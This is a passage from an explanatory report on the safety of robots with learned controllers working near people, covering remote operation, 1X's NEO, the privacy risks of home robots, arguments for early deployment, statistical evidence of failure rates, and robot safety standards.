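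Ahn and colleagues therefore added protections that didn't depend on a language model. A robot paused if the force on its joints passed a threshold, and anyone could disengage it with a physical emergency stop. Staff removed unsafe objects from the area. At least one supervisor had to keep every robot in sight unless barriers closed off the robots' workspace. Unlike a remote operator, a supervisor in the same room can still reach the stop button when the network fails.

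One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, which were easier to watch because they moved less. This ratio limits how much help each robot can get. If each robot needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two robots in a group of five need it at once about 8% of the time. In a group of eight, this rises to about 19%. The supervisors also gave demonstrations by teleoperation, which the researchers prioritized even if this meant helping the autonomous robots less often.

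| Control | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 94.8% | 21% |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 4.0% | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 1.2% | 4.7% |

In AutoRT, RT-2 did so badly in unfamiliar surroundings that the researchers ran it less often. AutoRT is good evidence that a few people can run a large fleet of robots that gathers data, but little evidence about learned control near people, because RT-2 made barely one in 80 of the attempts and the results count completed tasks, not contacts with passers-by.

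The data slightly improved another learned controller, RT-1. It picked things up from different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0, and wiped successfully in 3 of 10, up from 1. After retraining on the teleoperated part alone, it again picked up nothing. Today's controllers are far better than either model, but written rules, physical stops and supervisors within sight would suit them too.

### When the operator is hidden

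In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. Researchers use the method to learn how people will treat a robot before anyone has built its controller. They might record how close participants stand, when they interrupt the robot, or whether they hand it things.

Having an operator control the robot is also a safety measure. Participants can react to a robot that appears autonomous without an experimental controller moving it within their reach. If the operator sees that someone is about to lean forward, the operator can hold the arm back. But the operator can make mistakes, so the researchers still need limits on speed and force, and a stop that works without the operator.

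Critics object that studies in which a hidden operator controls the robot give participants a false picture of what autonomous robots do. The operator understands mumbled speech, guesses what people want and recovers smoothly from errors. Participants may trust the robot for abilities that belong to the operator. If they later meet the autonomous version, they may stand too close to it or expect it to notice a raised hand.

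Riek's *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (2012) supports this criticism with data from 54 experiments published between 2001 and 2011. About 91% limited what the operator could make the robot do, but only 11% limited what the operator could recognise, so in most of the studies the robot could respond to anything a human could perceive. Only 3.7% reported measuring the operator's errors.

Defenders reply that the studies are meant to answer questions about people, not controllers. Researchers can also make the imitation more realistic by showing the operator only what the robot's sensors detect, adding a delay, and inserting mistakes at the rate the real controller makes them. If that controller misses one spoken request in five, the operator can ignore one in five.

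Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls the robot, work well for studying trust or personal space if researchers know how the real controller fails. They often don't know this for new learned controllers. A study showing that people are comfortable taking a cup from a robot doesn't establish that a learned controller will let go of the cup at the right moment.

The method also requires deceiving participants, so researchers normally need an ethics board's approval and explain the deception afterwards. Companies that demonstrate robots in public may do neither. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on home robots, describes an October 2024 event where Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. People controlled part of this remotely, but Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, did not mention it on stage. A guest who believed the robots were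 autonomous would have left with a false idea of how well learned control works in a crowd.

### 1X's NEO

The company 1X instead advertises its remote operators as a feature. Its home humanoid, NEO, is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg, and costs $20,000 or $499 a month. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely. Owners can also drive NEO themselves from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

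*NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), says that NEO can open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. The product page gives laundry as an example of a job for an expert. For many chores between these, 1X has not made clear whether NEO or an expert will do them. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. Fortune (2025) says that customers book cleaning sessions and a remote operator does the chores.

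Some tasks are off limits for 1X's NEO robot. SMARTmania reports that 1X will block cooking entirely at first. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X chief executive Bernt Børnich says NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things.

The load figures 1X publishes for NEO are capacities, not limits for work near people. NEO can lift 70 kg and carry 25 kg, and each arm can hold about 8 kg. Its hands can move at up to 8 m/s, several times the contact speeds calculated earlier for a light robot arm. 1X also gives a head injury criterion below 250. This score is based on how sharply a blow accelerates the head, and car crash tests commonly allow 700 or 1,000. A score below 250 suggests that a serious head injury is unlikely, but the force limits for industrial robots are meant to prevent much less serious harm.

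NEO's low weight would make a fall less dangerous. Assuming the same 0.8 m drop as for Digit 5, NEO's fall would release about 235 joules, less than a quarter of the energy of Digit 5's. NEO could still fall with a person in control. SMARTmania reports that in a journalist's early trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, even though a person in a headset was controlling all its movements.

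Owners of 1X's NEO robot can mark rooms as off limits. The Robot Report says 1X has promised that the robot will never enter these "no go" zones. SMARTmania points out that NEO then can't clean those rooms by itself either. Ynetnews' *NEO*, however, describes the zones as applying under remote control, which would leave the robot free to enter a bathroom autonomously while someone is undressing.

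The restrictions on households are mostly commercial. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the robot to personal, domestic use. They don't exclude homes with small children or frail people, although buyers will later have to accept separate terms of sale. The company planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to expand to other markets from 2027.

By late 2026, NEO had hardly any record in customers' homes. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at a Californian factory able to build 10,000 robots a year, and said it was sending the robots to its research laboratory and internal home testing. Employees received robots from the first weeks of production, according to SMARTmania, and some US customers were due to get theirs before the end of the year. Some buyers will have to wait longer, according to 1X's *NEO Factory*. In October, Market Business News still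 described the company's delivery dates as plans rather than evidence of widespread use.

It is reasonable to give the first robots to employees, because they are more likely than customers to understand the machine and report problems. But their families and visitors will also be around it, and employees may be more forgiving than customers.

1X expects to need fewer experts over time. In January 2026 it introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look, then turns the video into movements. SMARTmania reports that the model took 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement and had trouble with pouring. If an operator cost $25 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 20 hours of the operator's time, with no money left for other costs. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to reduce supervision, even if the robot isn't ready.

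### Privacy in a home with remote operators

A remote operator can't drive a robot safely without seeing the home. NEO's operators look through two wide-angle cameras in its head, at about the eye level of an adult. SMARTmania reports that the operators are 1X employees in the United States, and that an owner has to schedule each session and then admit the operator by voice or phone. While an operator is connected, the rings of light in place of the robot's ears change colour.

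BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that defenders compare using a remote operator to letting in a cleaner or an electrician. The comparison works for a scheduled visit by a vetted employee, but less well for the rest of the week, because the robot and its cameras stay in the home after a cleaner would have left. A hacker could look around the home and might also be able to move the robot's arms. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes an online commenter's fear that police with a warrant could order an operator to search a home while its owner was out.

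Recordings create a further risk because people may see them long after the session. Børnich told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025): "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better." 1X says that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. But even when an owner has opted out and NEO is working autonomously, it sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers, which are not supposed to store it.

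Privacy promises about home robots have failed before. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes to provide training data. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the images, and some of them shared pictures in closed social-media groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but the companies said the sharing broke their contracts.

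Buyers need written rules about who can see recordings and how long the company keeps them. The pre-order terms require customers to accept 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers matters such as contact details, payments and use of the website but doesn't mention what the robot's cameras and microphones record. 1X should have a policy for the robot in place before an operator first connects.

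The owner's consent also doesn't cover everyone in the home. A visiting friend or a child's playmate may not know what the coloured rings mean. 1X says it can blur people in the operator's view, which protects faces but not the letters on a table. Blurring may also make it harder for the operator to keep people safe. Someone guiding a robot's arm past a child needs to see where the child's fingers are and whether the child is about to grab the arm. The software could blur only faces and leave hands and bodies visible, but the operator would still see much of a family's private life.

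## The case for early autonomous use among people

Supporters of early autonomous use think a robot should start working by itself in ordinary homes and workplaces while it still makes mistakes, because developers will find many of those mistakes only there. Supervision also takes up a person's time and leaves developers unsure how the robot would manage alone.

1X comes closest to holding this view in full. When it announced its factory, it quoted its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying that "more robots mean the fastest path to physical AI". Figure and Physical Intelligence, a US company that makes the π0 series of VLAs for other firms' robots, share parts of the view, but none of the three companies wants to remove every limit.

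### Situations that no test room contains

Every home has different objects in different places. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives this as the reason most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where little changes. According to TBPN Digest's *1x technologies ceo on deploying 100 neo humanoid robots into homes* (2025), 1X thinks a factory yields only 20 to 30 hours of useful training data before a robot stops learning anything new, while homes keep producing new situations.

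Figure's pilot at a BMW plant shows how repetitive factory work can be. Market Business News reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. If 1X is right, the robot learned little about handling new things after the first 30 hours or so. The remaining hours could still reveal worn parts and rare faults, so long factory runs remain useful for safety.

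Robots' skill in familiar conditions carries over poorly to new ones. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve learned controllers for humanoids that move around and handle objects. XR-1, the best on unfamiliar tasks, succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at tasks it had trained on but 25.2% at new ones. In *DexWild* (2025), controllers trained only on robot data succeeded in 64.7% of attempts in the places where researchers had collected the data, but 22.0% in entirely new places.

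Training in more places helps robots work in unfamiliar ones. When Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on data from different numbers of places, the version trained on about 100 did nearly as well in unfamiliar test rooms as one that had trained in those rooms. Data from paid work also helps. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, reports in a post by Physical Intelligence (2026) that adding its recordings to the model's early training cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times a remote worker had to step in.

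Supporters apply the same reasoning to safety. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports the views of Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data. Cass says robots need to learn from every failure and unexpected situation in homes with children, pets, clutter and changing light. Makers of self-driving cars spent billions of dollars and more than a decade building systems to do this, and humanoids are about ten years behind. This is a good reason to collect failures from real homes, but also a reason to doubt that humanoids are ready to work alone in them.

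### Variety without robots in the room

Developers can collect much of this variety without using a robot. People film themselves doing everyday tasks for Index, Figure's collection of human video.

Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that each 1,000 hours of this video covers 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered homes on spoken command.

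In one comparison in *DexWild*, controllers trained on a mixture of human and robot data succeeded in 68.1% of attempts on average, compared with 13% for those trained on robot data alone. But controllers trained only on human data succeeded in 3.6% of attempts even in the places where the robot data came from. Developers therefore need some robot data, though they can collect it in a laboratory and rely on people with cameras for most of the variety in the data.

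Human video shows how people fold towels, but not whether a toddler will grab a robot's leg or a tired parent will step over its arm. This gap matters more for safety than for skill, and developers need to put a robot among people to fill it. An operator could control the robot, but would avoid many of the mistakes the learned controller would make, so nobody would see how people respond to them. This is the best part of the argument from realism, and it justifies a much smaller experiment than a general release.

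### A restricted test measures the restricted robot

If developers test a robot only at a quarter of its speed and in half its workspace, they learn how it behaves under those limits, and they may have to repeat much of the work when they lift them. Limits can also stop a controller from learning its task.

*Lessons Learned from Utilizing Guided Policy Search for Human-Robot Handovers* (Kshirsagar, Faibish and colleagues, 2022) describes training a Franka Panda arm to reach for a person's hand. The arm has built-in limits on the position, speed and torque of its joints, and on how abruptly the gripper may move. A controller trained in simulation exceeded these limits, and the real arm halted almost immediately. Penalising high torques during training reduced them too little, and when the researchers capped the torques in simulation, the robot barely moved.

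They then trained the controller on the real arm, which again ran into its limits and halted. They reduced the workspace by trial and error until the arm no longer halted. They call the reduction severe but don't say how large it was. In tests inside the smaller workspace, the gripper ended an average of 4.2 cm from a stationary hand. Training with four more target positions reduced this to 2.9 cm.

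Moving hands were harder. After training on recorded hand movements, the gripper missed by 12.4 cm on average and by 79 cm in the worst case, even though that hand movement closely resembled one from training. The arm stayed within its built-in limits throughout. With more target positions, the average miss fell to 3.8 cm and the worst to 13.9 cm. The limits made the controller harder to train, but misses as large as 79 cm are a good reason to have them.

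The learning method was part of the problem because it could not easily account for fixed limits. Developers can now train a controller with those limits active, as Mohnot and colleagues did with the humanoid that stopped thrashing after retraining.

Restrictions also make tasks take longer. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm put small boxes into four larger ones while a person packed, inspected and refilled items nearby. The robot slowed in steps as the person came within 1.6 m. When it chose among the four boxes at random, it averaged 60% of its normal speed and took 24.7 seconds per task. When it filled them in order, it averaged 55% and took 26.8 seconds.

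The researchers then trained a program to predict how much each choice would slow the robot over roughly the next 14 seconds. The robot used the predictions to pick a box away from where the person was likely to be. Its average speed rose to 74% of normal, and the time per task fell to 18.6 seconds.

The study did not include a run without slowdowns, but multiplying each time by the average speed gives a rough estimate of how long the same movements would take at full speed:

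- Random choice: 24.7 × 0.60 ≈ 14.8 seconds
- Learned choice: 18.6 × 0.74 ≈ 13.8 seconds

By this estimate, the slowdowns added about 10 seconds to each task with random choice and about 5 seconds with learned choice. Better planning roughly halved the delay without loosening the safety rule. The method relies on people repeating their work fairly regularly, so it would probably help less in a home.

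The complaint about restricted tests is correct, but it matters only if developers plan to lift the restrictions later. A robot that will work under the same restrictions should be tested under them.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence ran its π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. The robots had two arms on a wheeled base and did jobs such as putting dishes in the sink. In comparison runs in mock homes, π0.5 completed 83% of the steps in cleaning tasks, and 94% when told to move particular objects into a drawer. If a job had five steps, each with an independent 83% chance of success, the robot would finish the whole job about 39% of the time. The model sent its commands to simple motor controllers, with no separate program to detect collisions.

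Figure's 30-home test of Helix 2.5, mentioned earlier, was stricter. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, says Figure rented the homes, which were in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules:

- The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with up to a minute for each.
- It had up to three minutes to fold each towel, with the corners within an inch of one another.
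- To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third and leave the cover smooth.
- Figure trained the robot for these tasks elsewhere, with other toys, towels and bedding, and did not adjust the controller between homes.
- A partly finished task counted as a failure, as did any run in which a person intervened for safety.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese account of the results. The graders did not know which version of the controller they were scoring. A version with the same task training but no Index video succeeded 9% of the time. Helix 2.5 also matched the success rate of its predecessor, which had been tested at a single site and trained on twice as much task data, collected at that site.

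This is strong evidence that a learned controller can work in unfamiliar rooms. It also weakens the argument for early release, because the improvement came from videos of people, not from robots placed with families. None of the three tasks involved another person. The failures include both harmless ones, such as a crooked towel, and any runs that someone stopped for safety, so the success rate doesn't show how often the robot became dangerous. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a household product would have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances, and succeed almost every time.

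Some robots already do paid work with less supervision than most home robots get. Ultra, another partner of Physical Intelligence, reports that a robot packed customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra's remote workers step in when the model gets stuck, and their corrections become training data. A packing station is far more orderly than a living room, but this arrangement lets a robot work mostly alone while keeping some human supervision.

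### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to injuries if people have to keep doing work that a robot could do. According to Mint, Wei Ding, chief executive of Noble Machines, told the Wall Street Journal that working close to toxic chemicals or "inches away from heavy machinery" is very dangerous for people. The company is developing a two-legged robot for places such as mines and construction sites.

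To weigh this argument, developers would need to know how many injuries an hour of robot work prevents and how many it causes. Ding's remarks include neither number. The benefit is greatest when the robot replaces everyone in the dangerous area, which leaves no one within its reach. The argument therefore supports using robots in hazardous places more than using them beside people. It applies to shared spaces only if some workers have to stay, for example to guide the robot or repair a machine.

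In homes, waiting for robots mainly hurts people who can't do chores themselves, since a healthy buyer loses little by folding towels for another year. 1X hopes eventually to help elderly and disabled people, but eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that the company is still working on these uses. A 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in later life, described by Market Business News, found benefits for depression and quality of life along with concerns about safety. Those studies covered robots for company and communication as well as physical help, so they provide little evidence of what people lose by waiting for a humanoid.

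### Light and slow robots

Some supporters say that a suitable robot poses little risk to begin with. In *Neo humanoid robot*, Koetsier interviews Dar Sleeper of 1X, who considers most humanoids too dangerous for homes and argues for soft, quiet machines. His argument gives 1X a commercial advantage over its heavier rivals, but the earlier estimates of fall energy support it.

Low weight doesn't make every movement safe. NEO's hands can still move fast, and even a slow robot can spill hot tea or leave a toy on the stairs. The argument is convincing for a robot that can't move fast near people and handles only harmless things, but much weaker for one that is merely lighter than its competitors.

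### Staged release

Supporters don't propose to put thousands of untested robots into homes at once. 1X's plan has four stages:

1. Employees test robots in their own homes.
2. Selected customers receive robots under non-disclosure agreements.
3. Early-access buyers get priority delivery.
4. Subscribers and customers outside the United States receive robots later.

TBPN Digest describes a plan by 1X to put its robots into homes when they might succeed at half their tasks, then use praise and corrections to improve them.

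The company is also expanding what the robot may do by itself. In the home trials it announced for NEO Gamma, an earlier model, the robot controlled its own balance and movement while operators handled navigation and chores, according to Maginative's *1X Announces Home Trials for NEO Gamma Humanoid Robots*. SMARTmania reports that the first buyers' robots will be able to do only basic chores alone. The Robot Report says software updates will add abilities.

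Widening permissions task by task is sensible, because a robot that has reliably carried laundry has not shown that it can carry a kettle. But this approach works only if the robot can identify which task it is doing. In January, 1X (2026) announced a model that it says can turn any request into autonomous action, even for tasks NEO has never encountered. Its demonstrations included ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair. Hair brushing brings the robot into contact with the head, where industrial force limits are among the strictest. If owners can ask for anything, 1X needs a reliable way to refuse requests for tasks it hasn't yet approved.

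The size of each stage also matters. Suppose every robot moves for two hours a day and a dangerous fault occurs once in 20,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots would have the fault about once every 100 days, so a two-month trial could easily miss it. A fleet of 10,000 would have it about once a day. 1X says it sold more than 10,000 robots in five days and plans to be able to build over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. A small first stage gives little protection if the next one begins before rare faults have had time to appear.

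Secrecy can weaken the process further. A non-disclosure agreement may let a company fix faults without bad publicity, but it can also keep other makers and later buyers from learning about close calls. A better agreement would protect technical secrets but let customers report anything that endangered someone.

### People who did not choose the risk

According to SMARTmania, Børnich calls trading home data for a better robot a kind of social contract. eWeek calls the release a real-world experiment in which buyers help train the system. But the buyer is often not the only person near the robot. Children, visitors and cleaners share the risk, but they don't get the explanation or the chance to refuse that participants in a research study would get.

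Supporters can reply that families already make such choices for others. Parents decide whether to keep a large dog, and hosts decide whether to light a fire. An owner can tell guests about the robot or switch it off before they arrive. This reply is fair for adult guests but weaker for small children, who can't follow a warning. People have also had far longer to learn how dogs and fires behave than how robots do.

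Co-workers are in a different position because an employer may be able to assign them to work beside a robot, and they could lose their jobs if they refuse. Testing first with a robot company's own employees doesn't solve this, because they too may feel unable to refuse. A company can reduce the problem by letting employees decline without giving a reason and by asking every adult in the home for consent.

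### The reward for moving early

Competition gives companies a reason to shorten the stages. Early sales bring in money and data that make the next robot easier to build. Gulf News describes an intensifying race among humanoid makers, and Mint reports that Agility Robotics planned to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Safety rules may arrive too late to slow the race. An ISO expert panel expects to publish by mid-2028 a standard on robots that can lose their balance, while Koetsier expects humanoids to leave their cages by April 2028.

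Supporters reply that a serious injury would ruin a company's reputation, so competition also gives companies a reason to be careful. Agility offers some evidence for this, since it kept Digit behind barriers for years and still won large customers. But those customers run factories and warehouses and can inspect a machine before they accept it. A household has to rely largely on the maker's claims and videos, and as Koetsier points out, a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles rare and messy situations. The first company to market also keeps its early sales, while an accident could damage trust in all of its competitors.

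### How far the case holds

Some early use in homes is justified because developers need to learn how people behave around an autonomous robot, but the robot needn't learn every skill there, since Figure achieved much of its improvement with human video. A developer could start with light robots in the homes of adults who have all agreed, allow a short list of harmless chores, and keep the speed and force limits on. Someone should be able to stop the robot at any time, and the developer should record close calls as carefully as finished chores.

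Such a trial would be slower and smaller than a commercial launch, and it would leave out many of the families that companies most want to reach. Some supporters would say that this loses the variety they need, but they can recover part of it by adding different kinds of home before they add children, frail people or more dangerous tasks. Developers can learn a lot from a home with an awkward staircase and a cluttered kitchen, even if everyone in it is a healthy adult.

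## How much evidence would justify lifting a restriction

A small trial without injuries is encouraging, but it provides little evidence of how rare dangerous failures are. Supporters of the five views disagree about how much more evidence developers need. Those who would keep people out of the robot's reach want evidence that the controller fails as rarely as a safety function. Those who rely on caps need less evidence about the controller, because the caps limit the harm it can do. Supporters of early use would accept far less evidence at the start and gather the rest while robots work among people.

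### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a robot fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). Testers want to know the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well. They usually draw the line at a probability of 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

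λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

The rule of three sets an upper limit on a robot's failure rate when testing has produced no dangerous failures. If the true rate were higher than 3/n per hour, the robot would get through n hours without a dangerous failure less than 5% of the time. After 3,000 hours without one, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the robot averages fewer than one dangerous failure every 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too short to show that.

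The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. Testers would then need about 4,700 or 6,300 hours, respectively, to show the same rate of one failure in 1,000 hours.

Testers also have to choose the length of the test in advance. A robot that fails on average once every 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a failure. If its developers restart the count after each failure, they have about an even chance of getting a clean run within 14 attempts. The upper bound on the failure rate also doubles if testers notice only half of the dangerous failures, so a clean record of n hours supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

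### Millions of hours for performance level d

Performance level d (PL d) allows at most one failure per million hours, and the strict end of its range is one per ten million. To show by testing alone that a robot stays below the first rate, developers need 3 million failure-free hours. For the second, they need 30 million. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would take about four years to log 3 million hours and 41 years to log 30 million.

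Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* cites more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if those hours included no dangerous failures, they would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 22,000 hours. This upper limit is 46 times the highest rate PL d allows. If robots failed at the upper limit, 1,000 of them working 20 hours a day would have nearly one dangerous failure a day.

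Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports that the hours also came from earlier models. Digit 5 is much heavier than its predecessor and has new legs and a new system for detecting people. The earlier models' hours are useful evidence about shared parts and typical warehouse problems, but Digit 5 has to build up most of its own record.

A total of hours also leaves out what went wrong. Punto Informatico reports that Digit 4 moved more than 100,000 loads at one GXO site with about 98% accuracy, which implies roughly 2,000 errors. Most may have been harmless. If Agility reviewed each error and published how many would have endangered someone nearby, customers would learn more than they can from total hours.

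Because Digit worked behind barriers, even a very dangerous robot could have completed those hours without injuring anyone. The hours can still provide indirect evidence about falls. Suppose the robots never fell, so the fall rate is below one in 22,000 hours. If someone in an open aisle were within falling distance 5% of the time, a fall near a person would happen at most about once every 430,000 hours. But this estimate assumes that people don't cause falls, and a worker who bumps into the robot or blocks its path might cause one.

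A light, slow Class I robot needs less evidence because its safety functions must meet only performance level b, which allows three to ten dangerous failures per million hours. Proving a rate that low by testing alone would still take 300,000 to 1 million hours. If the robot's construction keeps every possible contact harmless, developers can measure its contact forces instead of waiting for failures.

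### Retraining and new sites

The rule of three assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining changes the controller's parameters, so the new version may fail where the old one did not. Strictly speaking, testers then have to start counting again from zero.

Suppose that 100 robots work 20 hours a day and their developer retrains the controller every 30 days. Each version runs for a total of 60,000 hours across the fleet. Even with no incidents, the developer can never show that a version's incident rate is below one in 20,000 hours, however many years the fleet operates. The developer would need 5,000 robots to collect 3 million hours between updates.

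An update can improve one behaviour and worsen another, even when the new version shares most of its training with the old one and performs better on average. When Mohnot and colleagues retrained the humanoid controller SONIC to work with a safety filter, it violated safety limits less often but its movement error more than doubled. A reasonable compromise after an update is to keep the evidence for parts that have not changed, such as brakes and scanners, and to repeat any test whose result depends on the learned controller.

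A safety record is also weaker evidence about a new site, which may have dangers that the old sites lack. Suppose that none of the nine customer sites where Agility's robots work has a particular danger, such as a glass wall that confuses the sensors. If p is the share of all sites that have this danger, the chance of finding none in nine randomly chosen sites is (1 − p)⁹. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 28%, so more than a quarter of future sites could have the danger. More hours at the same nine sites would not lower that figure.

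NVIDIA reports that Agility expects Digit to adapt to unfamiliar layouts in hours instead of weeks by using larger controllers trained and checked in simulation. Faster adaptation would make the robot more useful, but its safety record would go out of date sooner.

### Simulation, stress tests and proof from parts

Ten thousand simulated robots running day and night would complete 3 million hours of testing in less than two weeks. Those hours are evidence only about failures that the simulator reproduces correctly. In the tests by Muraccioli and colleagues, a safety filter removed every violation in simulation but not on the real humanoid.

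Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at proving that there are none. Developers can use it to search for the worst moment for a person to step out or the worst load for the robot to carry, and then try those cases on the real machine. If the real results keep matching the predictions, testers have more reason to trust the simulated cases they haven't tried on the machine.

In a stress test, developers create rare events instead of waiting for them. They can push the robot, cut its radio link, shine a light into its cameras or send a dummy around a corner. By the earlier estimate, a detector that 20 people approach each hour can miss at most one approach in 20 million to reach PL d. To prove this, testers would need 60 million approaches without a miss, which would take 3 million hours of ordinary work. A hundred test rigs that each sent out a dummy every ten seconds could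 finish in about 70 days. But 60 million approaches by the same dummy in the same hall would cover very few of the situations that occur in ordinary work.

Stress tests are especially useful for balance because developers can measure how close a robot comes to falling without waiting for it to fall. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather proposes that organisations such as ASTM and IEEE define how to measure stability, while ISO and others set rules for how a humanoid must behave when it becomes unstable or a person does something unexpected.

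Engineers can also calculate the reliability of a safety function from the failure rates of its parts. If the failure of any one part disables the function, they add the rates. In the emergency stop described earlier, the controller and the part that detects the button press together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Manufacturers can test parts much faster than whole robots, because running 1,000 identical parts for 3,000 hours provides 3 million hours of evidence.

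A learned part still limits the failure rate that testers can claim with this method. If they can show only that a learned detector fails less than once in 20,000 hours, they can't claim a better rate for the whole chain, however reliable the other parts are.

### Standards for robots at work

Safety standards mostly require a risk assessment, safety functions of a given reliability, and tests of particular features. They seldom require a long record of harmless operation. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, states functional safety requirements that earlier editions only implied. It also adds test methods for its new robot classes and cybersecurity requirements where hacking could affect safety.

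The United States adopted the standard as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 on 29 October 2025, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. It makes the company that installs the robot mainly responsible for assessing the whole application. A robot needs a new assessment when its task or workspace changes. This fits the statistical argument, since evidence from one site may not apply to another. Neither version regulates how developers train the controller. An assessor can treat the controller as unpredictable and rely on the safety functions to stop the robot.

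This approach doesn't work for a robot that has to balance. *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal care robots does not cover industrial workplaces. An assessor can use ISO 10218 for a humanoid's arms, but there is no finished ISO standard for its legs.

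The planned standard ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so its experts are still reviewing the text. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright. A second part will cover how to install them for particular jobs. The draft does not cover homes, or robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It would therefore exclude a humanoid built only for remote driving, even though such a robot could fall on someone just as easily.

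Robot Today expected the standard to be published in 2026 or 2027, but ISO's expert panel now expects mid-2028. In September 2025, Aaron Prather, who led the IEEE study group, expected humanoid standards more broadly to take another 18 to 36 months, or until between March 2027 and September 2028 (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *Robotics*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

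Oitzman concludes that companies can't deploy humanoids safely alongside people until the standards are ready. Agility's timetable is faster, and techAU reports that the company expects Digit 5 to be generally available by the end of 2027. A North American technical report, TR R15.108, is meant to guide makers of balancing robots in the meantime, but it will not be mandatory, and Agility still described it as under development when it announced Digit 5. Agility is a project leader for these efforts, so it has practical experience to contribute, but the rules will also affect its own sales. Its first customers should ask for the evidence behind its safety claims instead of relying on a standard that does not exist yet.

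### Standards for robots at home

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including robots that help people at home. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee says a revision was moving into final approval in May 2026. Under the standard, developers must identify hazards and assess risks for the intended use. According to related guidance, a robot can also cause harm without touching anyone, for instance by behaving unpredictably.

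Lee objects that the standard has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots react to each other. For example, a robot might stop to let an elderly person pass while the person waits for the robot. If both then start moving at once, they could collide even though the robot had detected the person and stopped correctly.

Lee also argues that a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in standardised rooms is not really a home robot, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in homes. This is a strong objection to selling such a robot to everyone, but a weaker one to a first trial limited to healthy adults, provided that the developer doesn't use the results to justify release to other households. Each group likely to behave differently around the robot needs its own evidence, because a clean record with people who step aside quickly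 is weak evidence of safety for people who can't.

### The EU machinery regulation

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) leaves manufacturers to assess most machines themselves and doesn't require them to follow a particular standard. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). If manufacturers follow an officially recognised standard, authorities presume that the machine complies with the requirements that standard covers. Otherwise, manufacturers have to demonstrate compliance in their technical file.

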